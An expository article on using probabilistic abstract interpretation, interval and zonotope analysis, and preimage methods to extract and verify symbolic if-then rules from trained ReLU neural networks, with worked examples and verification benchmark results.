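# Probabilistic abstract interpretation for extracting symbolic rules from trained neural networks

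## Neural networks, rules and abstract interpretation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Training sets these constants so that the function fits a collection of examples. They then stay fixed, and the network turns any input (an image, a row of sensor readings) into an output (a class, a number) through a known sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. Probabilistic abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that can estimate how often the outputs of such a function fall into various categories, without running it on every input. It describes values coarsely, such as "positive" or "between 0 and 1", and tracks how much probability falls under each description from layer to layer. The result can be read as symbolic rules, such as "if the input lies in this region, the output is class 3 with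 probability 0.9". The theory was developed for ordinary computer programs. The small, recent body of work that applies it directly to neural networks consists mainly of two papers by Zhuofan Zhang and Herbert Wiklicky of Imperial College London, *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) and its sequel, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026).

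Anyone who has a trained network's weights can inspect its entire computation. As Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a network can be rewritten as a straight-line program, which is a list of assignments without loops, where each neuron is a variable that receives a value at most once. Reading that program explains very little, because a neuron on its own usually has no clear meaning, unlike a variable that holds the altitude in a flight-control program.

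Testing has a different limit, which is that it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so there are 256^784 such images, a number with 1,889 digits. Most of them are noise that nobody would feed to a network, but the ones that matter still far outnumber any test set. Testing therefore gives no guarantee about the remaining inputs, and Singh and colleagues note that some of those may be common once the network is in use. Some questions about all inputs at once can in principle be answered exactly, such as whether a network of the simple kind described below keeps its classification across a whole region of inputs. But that problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case, so practical methods mostly approximate the answer.

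### A layer, and a network small enough to check

A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is the matrix of weights, with one row for each neuron in the layer, and b is the list of biases, one per neuron. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of one layer is the input of the next.

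The difficulty comes from ReLU. Without it, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. ReLU makes each neuron either on (its sum is positive and passes through) or off (it outputs zero), so the network applies a different linear formula for each combination of on and off neurons. With n neurons, there can be as many as 2^n combinations.

Zhang and Wiklicky introduce their method on a very small network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −3 and 3. All weights are 1 and all biases are 0. The two hidden neurons therefore compute the same thing,

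h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

and the output is y = ReLU(h1 + h2). For the input (2, −1) both hidden neurons have the value 1 and the output is 2. For (1, −3) the sum is −2, both hidden neurons are at zero, and so is the output. A little algebra reduces the whole network to y = 2 · max(0, x1 + x2). In this case, then, reading the weights does work, which is what makes the example useful: one can compare any approximate analysis of it with the exact answer.

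### What a rule is, and how to measure one

A rule is a statement of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, then the output satisfies that one". The condition can also concern the values in a hidden layer. People have extracted such rules from networks since 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers. Most of these extraction methods are designed for inputs that are true or false or fall into named categories, so continuous inputs typically need to be divided into ranges first.

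Some rules always hold, and others hold most of the time. Measuring how often a rule holds requires a probability distribution over the inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over the square [−3, 3]². A rule's coverage is the probability that an input meets its condition, and its confidence is the probability that its conclusion holds given that the condition holds.

| Rule for the example network | Coverage | Confidence |
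|---|---|---|
| if x1 > 0 and x2 > 0, then y > 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| if x1 > 0, then y > 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| if x1 > 0 and x2 < 0, then y > 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| if x1 + x2 > 0, then y > 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

For a given positive x1, the output is positive when x2 exceeds −x1, which has probability (3 + x1)/6. Since x1 averages 1.5 between 0 and 3, the rule's confidence is 4.5/6, or 3/4. Coverage and confidence depend on the input distribution as well as the network, so changing the distribution would change the rule's coverage and quite possibly its confidence, even on the same network.

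The fidelity of a set of rules is the share of inputs on which the rules, taken together, give the same answer as the network. For example, the pair "if x1 > 0, then y > 0; otherwise y = 0" agrees with the network on 3/4 of the square if we only compare whether the output is zero or positive. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the rules with the true answers. Rules that perfectly reproduce a bad network have a fidelity of 1 but poor accuracy, which is the right outcome for someone who wants to find out what the network does.

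Comprehensibility is harder to define. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it as the ability to understand the rules, and the usual measure is size: the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. More comprehensible rules tend to have lower fidelity. Suppose each condition can only restrict one input to a range, and we divide each input's range into ten equal parts, giving 100 squares. The line x1 + x2 = 0 runs diagonally through ten of them, and in those ten any fixed answer is wrong half the time, so fidelity reaches 95 percent with up to 100 rules. If a condition can use the sum x1 + x2, two rules are enough for 100 percent fidelity. The choice of language for the conditions can matter more than the quality of the search, and for a real network nobody knows the right language beforehand.

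Rule extraction methods differ in what they need from the network, and the terms for them go back to a 1995 survey. "Pedagogical" methods only query the network and fit rules to the pairs of inputs and outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced one such method, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from the network's outputs. Other methods work on the weights. "Decompositional" methods derive rules for each hidden and output neuron and then chain them together, while "eclectic" methods examine the neurons but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs.

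Querying works on any model, including one whose weights are unavailable. But the extracted rules are based only on the inputs tried, so, as with testing, they may not hold for other inputs. They also don't describe the hidden layers. A method that works on the weights can, at least in principle, treat a whole region of inputs at once, as abstract interpretation does.

### Abstract interpretation

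Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave the general theory in a 1977 conference paper, *Abstract interpretation*. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, identify a precursor in Peter Naur's 1960s work on checking Algol programs. His procedure stepped through a program much as a computer would, but with descriptions of the operands in place of their values. The Cousots supplied the mathematics that relates such a run to the program's actual behaviour. After a software failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a French team examined the code with a prototype analyser based on abstract interpretation. Airbus was the main early user of another such analyser, Astrée, which searches C programs for errors such as division by zero.

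The theory begins with concrete values and abstract values. A concrete value is the set of all numbers that a variable might hold at some point in the program. An abstract value is one of a limited stock of descriptions. Five are enough for the signs of numbers: "none" (no number at all), "negative", "zero", "positive" and "any". "None" is the most precise and "any" the least. The three signs lie between them, and none of the three is more precise than another. The notation a ⊑ b means that a is at least as precise as b.

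Two maps connect the collections. The abstraction α takes a set of numbers to the most precise description that fits all of them, so α({1, 5}) is "positive" and α({−1, 4}) is "any". The concretization γ goes the other way and takes a description to the set of all numbers that fit it, so γ(positive) is the set of all positive numbers. The two maps form a Galois connection if, for every set S and every description a,

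α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

In other words, a description is correct for a set exactly when it is the best description of that set or a looser one. Substituting α(S) for a gives S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so going from a set of numbers to its description and back never loses a number, though it usually adds some. For example, {1, 5} comes back as the set of all positive numbers.

A Galois connection is convenient, but some useful abstractions lack one. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) gives the example of enclosing a disk in a polygon. There is no smallest such polygon, because cutting off another corner always improves the fit. The abstractions used for neural networks often have no best approximation either, so Singh and colleagues require only that S ⊆ γ(α(S)).

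Next, each operation of the program needs an abstract version that works on descriptions. For the addition of two numbers it looks like this:

| | negative | zero | positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **negative** | negative | negative | any |
| **zero** | negative | zero | positive |
| **positive** | any | positive | positive |

The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but when one number is positive and the other is negative, their signs alone don't determine the sign of the sum, which can be positive (3 − 1), negative (1 − 3) or zero (2 − 2).

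An analysis is sound if its result covers every behaviour that can occur. For a single operation f with abstract version f#, this means that f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every description a. In other words, if the input numbers fit the description of the input, the results fit the description of the output. In the corner of the table, "any" is sound but "positive" would not be. A sequence of sound steps is also sound, so one can check each layer of a network separately and then chain them.

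Mistakes are easy to make here, even with signs. Cousot and Cousot cite a sign analysis published in 1972 that used the schoolbook rule "negative times positive is negative". The rule fails if zero counts as positive, since −1 × 0 is 0. Describing zero separately, as in the table, avoids the problem.

The example network can also be run on signs. If both inputs are positive, their sum is positive, ReLU leaves it positive, and so both hidden neurons and the output are positive. These few steps prove the rule "if x1 > 0 and x2 > 0, then y > 0" for infinitely many inputs. The same method proves that the output is zero if both inputs are negative, because their sum is negative and ReLU turns it into zero.

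With one positive and one negative input, the sum is "any". ReLU removes the negative possibilities, leaving "zero or positive". None of the five descriptions covers exactly this case, so the analysis must return "any", even though the output can never be negative. Adding "zero or positive" as a sixth description would fix this, but no sound analysis based on signs alone could distinguish zero from positive here, because both occur.

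The analysis can also be imprecise when the true answer is simple. If the weights of the output neuron are changed to 1 and −1, it computes ReLU(h1 − h2), which is always zero because the hidden neurons are identical. But the sign analysis describes each neuron separately and doesn't record that the two are equal, so for two positive inputs it computes "positive minus positive", which is "any". A sound analysis can fail to prove a true property in this way, but it never proves a false one.

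Finer descriptions, such as intervals or the many-sided shapes known as zonotopes, narrow the undecided part but do not change the kind of answer. A region where the output is positive for 999 inputs out of 1,000 and a region where it is positive for half of them are both labelled "not proved", even though the difference matters for many purposes.

When the sign analysis returns "any", it doesn't show how often the result is positive, negative or zero. Those probabilities depend on how the inputs are distributed. For the example network with x1 positive and x2 negative, the sum under the uniform distribution is positive half the time and negative half the time, and it is exactly zero with probability 0. If x2 only ever falls between −1 and 0, the input signs are unchanged, but the sum is now positive with probability 5/6. Zhang and Wiklicky start from the input distribution and try to follow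 it through every layer of a trained network. In exchange, they give up soundness. In the grids paper, they describe the probabilistic result as "not safe", since it describes the average case, while the classical analysis covers the worst case.

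## Proving that a rule holds for every input in a region

A rule without exceptions is the easiest to rely on because it holds for any distribution of inputs. Sign analysis can prove such rules, but only for very large regions such as "both inputs positive". Intervals allow much finer conditions, and researchers working on rule extraction applied them to neural networks as early as the 1990s.

### Validity interval analysis

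Decompositional methods, which derive rules neuron by neuron, work only if each neuron stands for something recognisable. Single neurons in ordinary trained networks rarely do. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) presents validity interval analysis, a method for extracting rules from such networks that treats the network as a whole.

Thrun's networks used a sigmoid in place of ReLU, a smooth increasing function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The method gives every neuron an interval in which its value has to lie, starting from [0, 1] if there is no better information. It then takes two neighbouring layers at a time:

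1. Run the sigmoid backwards on each neuron of the later layer. This turns the interval for the neuron's value into an interval for its weighted sum, so all the conditions are now linear in the values of the earlier layer.
2. In the forward phase, find the smallest and largest weighted sum that each later neuron can have under these conditions. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising linear expressions, does this. Wherever the new range is narrower than the old interval, it takes the interval's place.
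3. In the backward phase, find the smallest and largest value that each earlier neuron can have, given the intervals in the later layer.

These steps repeat through all the layers in both directions. The intervals never grow, so the process converges, and it removes only values that are incompatible with the starting intervals.

Thrun proves a rule by assuming that it has an exception and looking for a contradiction. Suppose the rule is "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", and the network chooses C whenever its output exceeds some threshold. The analysis starts by restricting the inputs to the box and the output to the interval from 0 to the threshold. If it reaches a contradiction, no input in the box can produce such an output, so the rule holds for all of them. If it doesn't, the rule may or may not hold.

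The same steps work on the example network, with ReLU in place of the sigmoid. The proof of the rule "if x1 is in [1, 3] and x2 is in [0, 3], then y > 0" starts by assuming that y = 0 for some input in this box. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [1, 6], so the values of both hidden neurons do too, and the output lies in [2, 12]. This contradicts the assumption that y = 0, which proves the rule.

If x2 ranges over [−3, 0] instead, the sum lies in [−2, 3], the hidden neurons in [0, 3] and the output in [0, 6]. The output interval includes 0, so the forward phase can't settle whether the rule holds. In the backward phase, y = 0 requires both hidden neurons to be zero, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at least 1, x2 is at most −1, and its interval shrinks to [−3, −1]. Further passes change nothing. The rule remains unproved, and it is false, since the input (1, −3) gives 0. But the analysis does prove that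 the output is positive on the discarded part of the region, where x1 is in [1, 3] and x2 is greater than −1 and at most 0.

The proof needs a candidate rule, and Thrun describes two ways to find one. The first starts from a single input, whose class is already known from the network's output, and enlarges a box around it in small steps as long as the proof succeeds. The second starts with very general rules, such as "everything is in C", and splits each rule that fails into rules about smaller boxes. He also suggests training a decision tree on the same data as the network and testing the tree's rules.

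He tried the first way on a network with five hidden neurons that modelled a five-jointed robot arm standing on a table. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule read, in effect, "if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, the position is safe". It didn't involve the other three joints, and it covered 17.1 percent of all configurations by volume.

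Few rules were so general. The first 10 together covered 30.2 percent of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8 percent, the first 1,000 61.6 percent, and the first 10,000 84.4 percent. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for more than half the space on average, which doesn't fit these figures.) The later rules were small boxes crowded along the boundary between safe and unsafe. That boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

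### What intervals leave out

A simpler form of interval propagation runs only in the forward direction and needs no linear programming. For a weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b, the lower bound uses the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

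Like the sign analysis, interval analysis does not record how two neurons depend on each other. Over the whole input square [−3, 3]², both hidden neurons of the example network lie in [0, 6], so the analysis computes a range of [−6, 6] for h1 − h2, although the true difference is always 0.

Identical neurons are an extreme case of this problem, which can also occur without them and without ReLU. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two inputs in [0, 1], where y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. The sum of y1 and y2 is 2·x1, which lies in [0, 2]. Interval analysis puts y1 in [0, 2] and y2 in [−1, 1], so it puts their sum in [−1, 3]. Thrun's method has a related weakness. He notes that it can miss correct rules because it analyses the layers of weights separately.

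Smaller boxes reduce the error, but slowly. If we divide the square into 14,400 squares with sides of 0.05, the computed range of h1 − h2 in one of them can still be [−0.1, 0.1]. With 784 inputs, as in a small greyscale image, halving every input's range would produce 2^784 boxes.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these links by describing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns ε1, ε2, …, each between −1 and 1. For the whole input square, x1 = 3ε1 and x2 = 3ε2. Both hidden neurons then have the sum 3ε1 + 3ε2, and subtracting one sum from the other gives exactly 0 because the shared unknowns cancel. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the zonotope gives the correct answer, [0, 2].

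ReLU complicates this. If a sum is certain to be positive, it passes through unchanged, and if it is certain to be negative, the result is 0. If it can be either, with a range from l < 0 to u > 0, no single linear expression is right. But ReLU(z) always lies between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl, with λ = u/(u − l).

A new unknown can represent the position between the lines. In the example, l = −6 and u = 6, so λ = 1/2 and the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 3. This gives

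h1 = 1.5 + 1.5ε1 + 1.5ε2 + 1.5ε3 and
h2 = 1.5 + 1.5ε1 + 1.5ε2 + 1.5ε4.

The analysis treats each ReLU separately, so the two neurons have different new unknowns. Their difference is 1.5ε3 − 1.5ε4, which lies in [−3, 3]. This range is half as wide as the interval result, but it is still not exactly 0. On the smaller box with x1 in [1, 3] and x2 in [0, 3], the sum is always positive, so no new unknowns appear. The zonotope then gives exactly 0, while intervals give [−5, 5].

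Zonotopes can give looser bounds than intervals. The expression for h1 can fall as low as −3, although ReLU never returns a negative number, so it is useful to keep the interval [0, 6] alongside it. Polyhedra, which can have any flat faces, would record more of the links. But according to Yang and colleagues, passing them through ReLU takes exponential computation in the worst case, which rules them out for large networks.

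Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied this method to deep networks in *AI2*, which they presented as the first sound and scalable analyser for such networks. AI2 could automatically prove that convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, were robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change its class. Its handling of ReLU was generic and rather slow, and later tools use methods designed specifically for ReLU, such as the pair of lines above.

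### How large the networks can be

The best recent evidence on scale comes from an annual competition, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 13 tools had to prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It computes linear bounds somewhat like the ones above and splits undecided cases into smaller ones. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, came third.

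Some of the tasks involve ordinary rules. One group concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. Another group includes if-then properties of networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. If certain inputs lie in given ranges, the prediction must lie in an expected range.

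The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't imply that the tools could prove everything about it. Its 18 tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them small enough to verify. The tools can fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. On six such networks, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994.

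Most proofs for image networks concern inputs close to one image. Singh and colleagues report that suitable abstractions scale to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers, but they distinguish these local properties from global ones, which don't refer to a particular test input. Global properties are hard even to state for images, because a single pixel has no clear meaning. A typical local property in the competition allows each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Treated as a rule, this property has a coverage of at most (2/255)^3072, or about 10^−6468, under the uniform distribution. That figure exaggerates the problem, because nearly all images under that distribution are noise, but the rule still applies only to slight variations of one image.

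These proofs are also slightly less certain than the word "proved" suggests. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the worst tool had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so rounding can change a result very close to a decision boundary.

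### Working backwards from the output

In forward analysis, someone must propose the region first. The alternative is to start with an output, such as "class 3", and look for all the inputs that lead to it, called its preimage. A readable description of the preimage would be a complete set of rules for that class.

Computing the preimage exactly requires treating every combination of on and off neurons separately, which is impractical for all but very small networks. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri and colleagues (2019) instead worked through all the layers to compute simplified preimages. One version lies entirely inside the true preimage and another encloses it. They used these approximations to extract simple control laws from networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who developed a faster method in *PREMAP*, report that the computation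 needed for the 2019 method grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

PREMAP starts with a box of inputs and computes a linear expression that is never greater than the network's output in that box. Wherever this lower bound is positive, the output is positive too, so "lower bound > 0" is the condition of a proved rule. Similarly, an upper bound gives a condition, "upper bound > 0", that holds for every input in the box with a positive output.

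The box with x1 in [1, 3] and x2 in [−3, 0], where the intervals failed, shows how much this can help. One lower bound for ReLU(z) is z, so each hidden neuron is at least x1 + x2 and the output is at least 2(x1 + x2). The method therefore finds the rule "if x1 + x2 > 0, then y > 0" without being given the condition, which is exact for this box. The upper bound is less successful. With l = −2 and u = 3, it is 1.2(x1 + x2) + 2.4, which is positive everywhere in the box except at the corner (1, −3).

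When the bounds are too loose, PREMAP divides the region in two and computes new bounds for each part. It can cut the range of one input in half, or it can separate the inputs that switch a chosen neuron on from those that switch it off. In the example, the second kind of cut makes the upper bound exact as well. PREMAP uses random sampling to estimate which region has the largest gap to the true preimage, and divides that region next. It also adjusts the slopes of the lower bounds to enlarge the proved region. The sampling only guides the search, so an unrepresentative sample can't make a rule false. The result is a set of non-overlapping polytopes (regions with flat sides), each of which is the condition of one rule.

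The table shows some of the results for polytopes inside the preimage. The program stopped when the polytopes covered a target share of the preimage, which was 90 percent for the first two rows and 75 percent for the others. The first two rows are averages over several outputs or networks.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of parking space | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
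| Aircraft collision avoidance | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 |
| Handwritten digits, changes of up to 0.09 per pixel | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 365.6 |

The approximation is much faster than an exact method, which took about 3,175 seconds for the parking network and 6,363 seconds for the aircraft networks. But these networks are tiny compared with those in the competition, and the difficulty can rise abruptly. When Zhang and colleagues allowed arbitrary changes to a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in the corner of a digit image, 7 polytopes covered 86.1 percent of the preimage. For a patch of 8 by 7 pixels, 954 polytopes covered only 21.4 percent. The rules can also be hard to read, because one inequality about a digit image can involve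 hundreds of pixels.

Because the polytopes don't overlap, adding their volumes gives how much of a region the proofs cover. In one region of the cart-and-pole task, the cart is right of centre and moving right, while the pole leans slightly right and is swinging left. PREMAP took 12.1 seconds to show that the network pushes left on at least 90 percent of this region. This is a rule with a confidence of at least 0.9 under the uniform distribution. Zhang and colleagues call such results exact guarantees, which requires exact volumes, but their pseudocode uses estimates. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents a successor, PREMAP2, which extends the method to convolutional networks and non-uniform input distributions and adds confidence intervals.

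### Rules with a few exceptions

Zhang and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a region for the pole and cart in which the network doesn't always choose the same action. After 6.9 seconds, it correctly reported that the property doesn't hold for every input in the region. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 94.9 percent of the inputs for which the property holds.

For a rule with exceptions, even one in a million, an ordinary verifier can return only "no" and an input that breaks the rule. In the example network, the rule "if x1 is in [1, 3] and x2 is in [−1, 0], then y > 0" has a single exception, the corner (1, −1), where the sum is zero. Its confidence under the uniform distribution is therefore 1. If x2 is in [−3, −1] instead, the confidence is 1/2. A sound analysis must reject both rules, and (1, −1) is a valid counterexample to each.

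## Replacing sets of values by probability distributions

To distinguish these two rules, an analysis has to record how much probability lies on each side of the boundary, which a set of possible values can't do. Wiklicky had worked on this problem for ordinary programs long before the papers on neural networks. In *Concurrent constraint programming*, Di Pierro and Wiklicky (2000) began developing a version of abstract interpretation that replaces sets with probability distributions. It represents program steps as matrices and replaces the Galois connection with the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, a construction from linear algebra.

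### A program step as a matrix

Suppose a variable can only have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A distribution over them is a column vector of four probabilities, such as p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). If a program step f changes 2 to 3 and leaves the other values alone, the probability of 2 is added to that of 3, so the new distribution is (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.1).

The lifted map F is the matrix that does this to any distribution. It has a column for each value before the step and a row for each value after it, with a 1 wherever f takes the column's value to the row's value:

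```
F =  1 0 0 0
     0 0 0 0
     0 1 1 0
     0 0 0 1
```

The map F on distributions is linear for every function f, even a nonlinear one such as ReLU, because the probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs that f maps to it.

The drawback is that the matrix for a whole program can be very large, because it needs a row for every combination of variable values and current program line. Di Pierro and Wiklicky's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2016), give the example of a six-line program that computes factorials. If its input can be as large as 9, the exact matrix has 18,144,050 rows. Recording only whether the result is even or odd reduces this to 100 rows.

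### From distributions to cells and back

We now divide the four values into the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The abstraction map A adds up the probability in each cell, so it takes p to (0.6, 0.4). We can't recover p from these totals, because many distributions share them. A classical concretization would return all of those distributions, but the pseudo-inverse A+ returns only one.

Di Pierro and Wiklicky, in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, define A+ by two conditions:

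- A A+ is the orthogonal projection onto the range of A.
- A+ A is the orthogonal projection onto the range of A+.

The range of a matrix is the set of all vectors it can produce. An orthogonal projection onto a range moves every vector to the nearest vector in that range. The conditions therefore require that mapping a vector from either of the two spaces to the other and back gives a result as close to the original as possible. Every finite matrix has exactly one pseudo-inverse.

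For cells, we can work out the conditions by hand. A can produce any vector of cell totals, so A A+ must leave all such vectors unchanged. If we put a probability of 1 on a cell C, A+ must therefore turn it into numbers that add up to 1 inside C and to 0 inside every other cell.

The matrix of an orthogonal projection is also symmetric. The entry of A+ A in row i and column j is the amount that value i receives if all the probability starts at value j. If i and j both belong to C, then by symmetry they receive equal amounts from C. Each value in C therefore gets 1 divided by the number of values in C. By the same symmetry, all the values in a different cell D receive equal amounts from C. These amounts add up to 0, so each is 0.

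A+ therefore spreads each cell's probability evenly over its values:

```
A =  1 1 0 0        A+ =  1/2   0
     0 0 1 1              1/2   0
                           0   1/2
                           0   1/2
```

It takes (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The result differs from p by 0.1 in each position, so the squared differences sum to 0.04. No other distribution that is constant within each cell has a smaller sum.

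The equation A A+ A = A also holds, and it corresponds to α(γ(α(S))) = α(S) for a Galois connection. In both theories, concretizing an abstraction and then abstracting it again loses no further information.

### The abstract version of a step

The abstract transformer is

f# = A' F A+

where A' is the abstraction map for the outputs, whose cells can differ from those of the inputs. From right to left, the formula spreads each cell's probability over its values, runs the step on all of them and adds up the results in each output cell. (Di Pierro and Wiklicky write distributions as rows, so their formula has the opposite order.) With the same cells on both sides, the example gives

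```
f# =  1/2  0
      1/2  1
```

Half of the first cell's probability stays there and half moves to the second cell, which keeps all of its own. Applied to (0.6, 0.4), this gives (0.3, 0.7), but the true result is (0.4, 0.6). The error comes from the value 2, the only one that changes cells. Its probability in p is 0.2, but the even spread raises this to 0.3.

Each entry of f# is the share of the values in one cell that f maps to another, so it equals the confidence of a rule if the inputs are evenly distributed over the cell. The lecture slides give the example of a test for prime numbers, with the even and the odd numbers from 1 to 100 as cells. The abstract test lets odd numbers through with probability 0.48 and even numbers with probability 0.02, because 24 of the 50 odd numbers are prime and only one of the 50 even numbers is. If the range extends to 10,000, the probability for odd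 numbers falls to 0.2456, although the test is the same.

In *Abstract Interpretation for Worst and Average Case Analysis*, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky call this construction the best approximation of the original step. For cells, this holds in the least-squares sense. For each of the four starting values, the errors are the differences between the true cell probabilities after the step and those that a matrix computes from the starting cell alone. Of all 2 by 2 matrices, f# has the smallest sum of squared errors over the four values, which is 1 here. But every value counts equally in this sum, even if it hardly ever occurs in practice.

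### Close approximations and safe ones

The classical theory requires approximations to be sound, or "safe". Di Pierro and colleagues instead require them to be close, meaning at the smallest possible distance from the true object. They illustrate the difference with a function whose 16 values are, in order, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 4, 3, 2, 8, 6, 6, 7, 9, 8, 8 and 7.

If one number must replace each pair of neighbours, the closest choice is their average. For the pair 8 and 4, the average is 6, while the tightest safe bounds are 4 and 8. Over all the pairs, the averages are at a distance of 3.54 from the original (the square root of the summed squared differences), compared with 5 for the upper bounds. If one number must replace the whole row, the closest is 6.19 and the tightest safe bounds are 2 and 9. The distance for 6.19 is 7.64, so the coarser average is less close to the original.

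A close approximation can be too high in one place and too low in another. Di Pierro and Wiklicky acknowledge that an average-case analysis is "not guaranteed to 'err on the safe side'". David Monniaux, and separately Patrick Cousot and Michaël Monerau, developed theories that do provide this guarantee by applying classical abstract interpretation to probabilistic programs.

The pseudo-inverse theory retains some safety. If we record only which probabilities are above zero, the maps between distributions and cells form an ordinary Galois connection. An entry of f# is 0 only if no value in the first cell leads to the second, and this also holds for a chain of steps. So if the calculation is exact and the number of values is finite, a result of exactly 0 or 1 is as certain as a classical proof. With continuous inputs, a probability of 0 still allows exceptions that have zero volume, such as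 the corner (1, −1) in the example network. Results strictly between 0 and 1 have no such guarantee.

### Measuring the loss

In the classical theory, one analysis can be more precise than another, but often two analyses can't be compared. Suppose two variables x and y are equal and can be 1 or 2. One analysis might find that both lie in {1, 2}, and another that x = y. Each excludes some cases that the other allows. *Measuring the Precision of Abstract Interpretations* (2001), by Di Pierro and Wiklicky, proposed comparing analyses numerically, using distances in vector spaces.

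Di Pierro, Sotin and Wiklicky (2008), in *Relational Analysis and Precision via Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, give a formula. Let R = A+ A be the round trip on the input side, and P = A'+ A' the one on the output side. If P F = P F R, then it makes no difference to the abstract result whether the details within the input cells are kept or averaged, and the analysis is called complete. Otherwise, the loss is

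‖P F − P F R‖

The norm ‖ ‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the example with four values, the loss is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The loss can also be zero for the property of interest, as in the factorial program. Whether a product is even depends only on whether its factors are, so tracking parity loses no information about whether the result is even. With inputs from 0 to 10, all equally likely, the abstract program returns an odd result with probability 0.18182. This matches the exact answer, 2/11, since only 0! and 1! are odd.

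The norm measures the worst-case loss, although the analysis itself is an average. The error for p is at most 0.71 times the distance between p and its evenly spread version. That distance is 0.2, so the bound is about 0.14, and the actual error, measured in the same way, is 0.1. An analysis that has only the cell totals can't calculate the distance.

Di Pierro and colleagues use the measure to decide whether tracking several variables together is worthwhile. In one small program, which sets x to 2y, the abstraction records each variable's remainder on division by 4. The loss for the joint remainders is 1.64 if the analysis tracks the two variables separately and 1.41 if it tracks them together. With three variables, joint tracking needs 64 abstract values and separate tracking needs 12.

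Tracking variables separately also changes what the pseudo-inverse does. Suppose y is a copy of x, which is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 2. The separate totals are (0.7, 0.3) for each variable. Every pair of values contributes to two totals, one for x and one for y, so the cells overlap and A+ no longer spreads probability evenly. It gives the pair (1, 1) a probability of 0.45 and (2, 2) only 0.05, with 0.25 for each of the two pairs that can't occur. If x is certain to be 1, A+ even gives (2, 2) a probability of −0.25. The least-squares conditions allow negative numbers, and the result is sure to be a distribution only when the cells don't overlap.

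Classical abstract interpretation now also has numerical measures, such as the one in *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations*.

### The link to linear regression

Linear regression usually models the data y as y = Xβ + ε, where X is a known matrix, β is the list of unknown weights and ε is random error. The least-squares estimate of β is X⁺y.

In the example, the data is the distribution p, and each column of X is the uniform distribution over one cell, so X is A+. The pseudo-inverse of A+ is A, so the fitted weights are Ap = (0.6, 0.4). Abstracting a distribution is therefore the same calculation as a regression on the cells.

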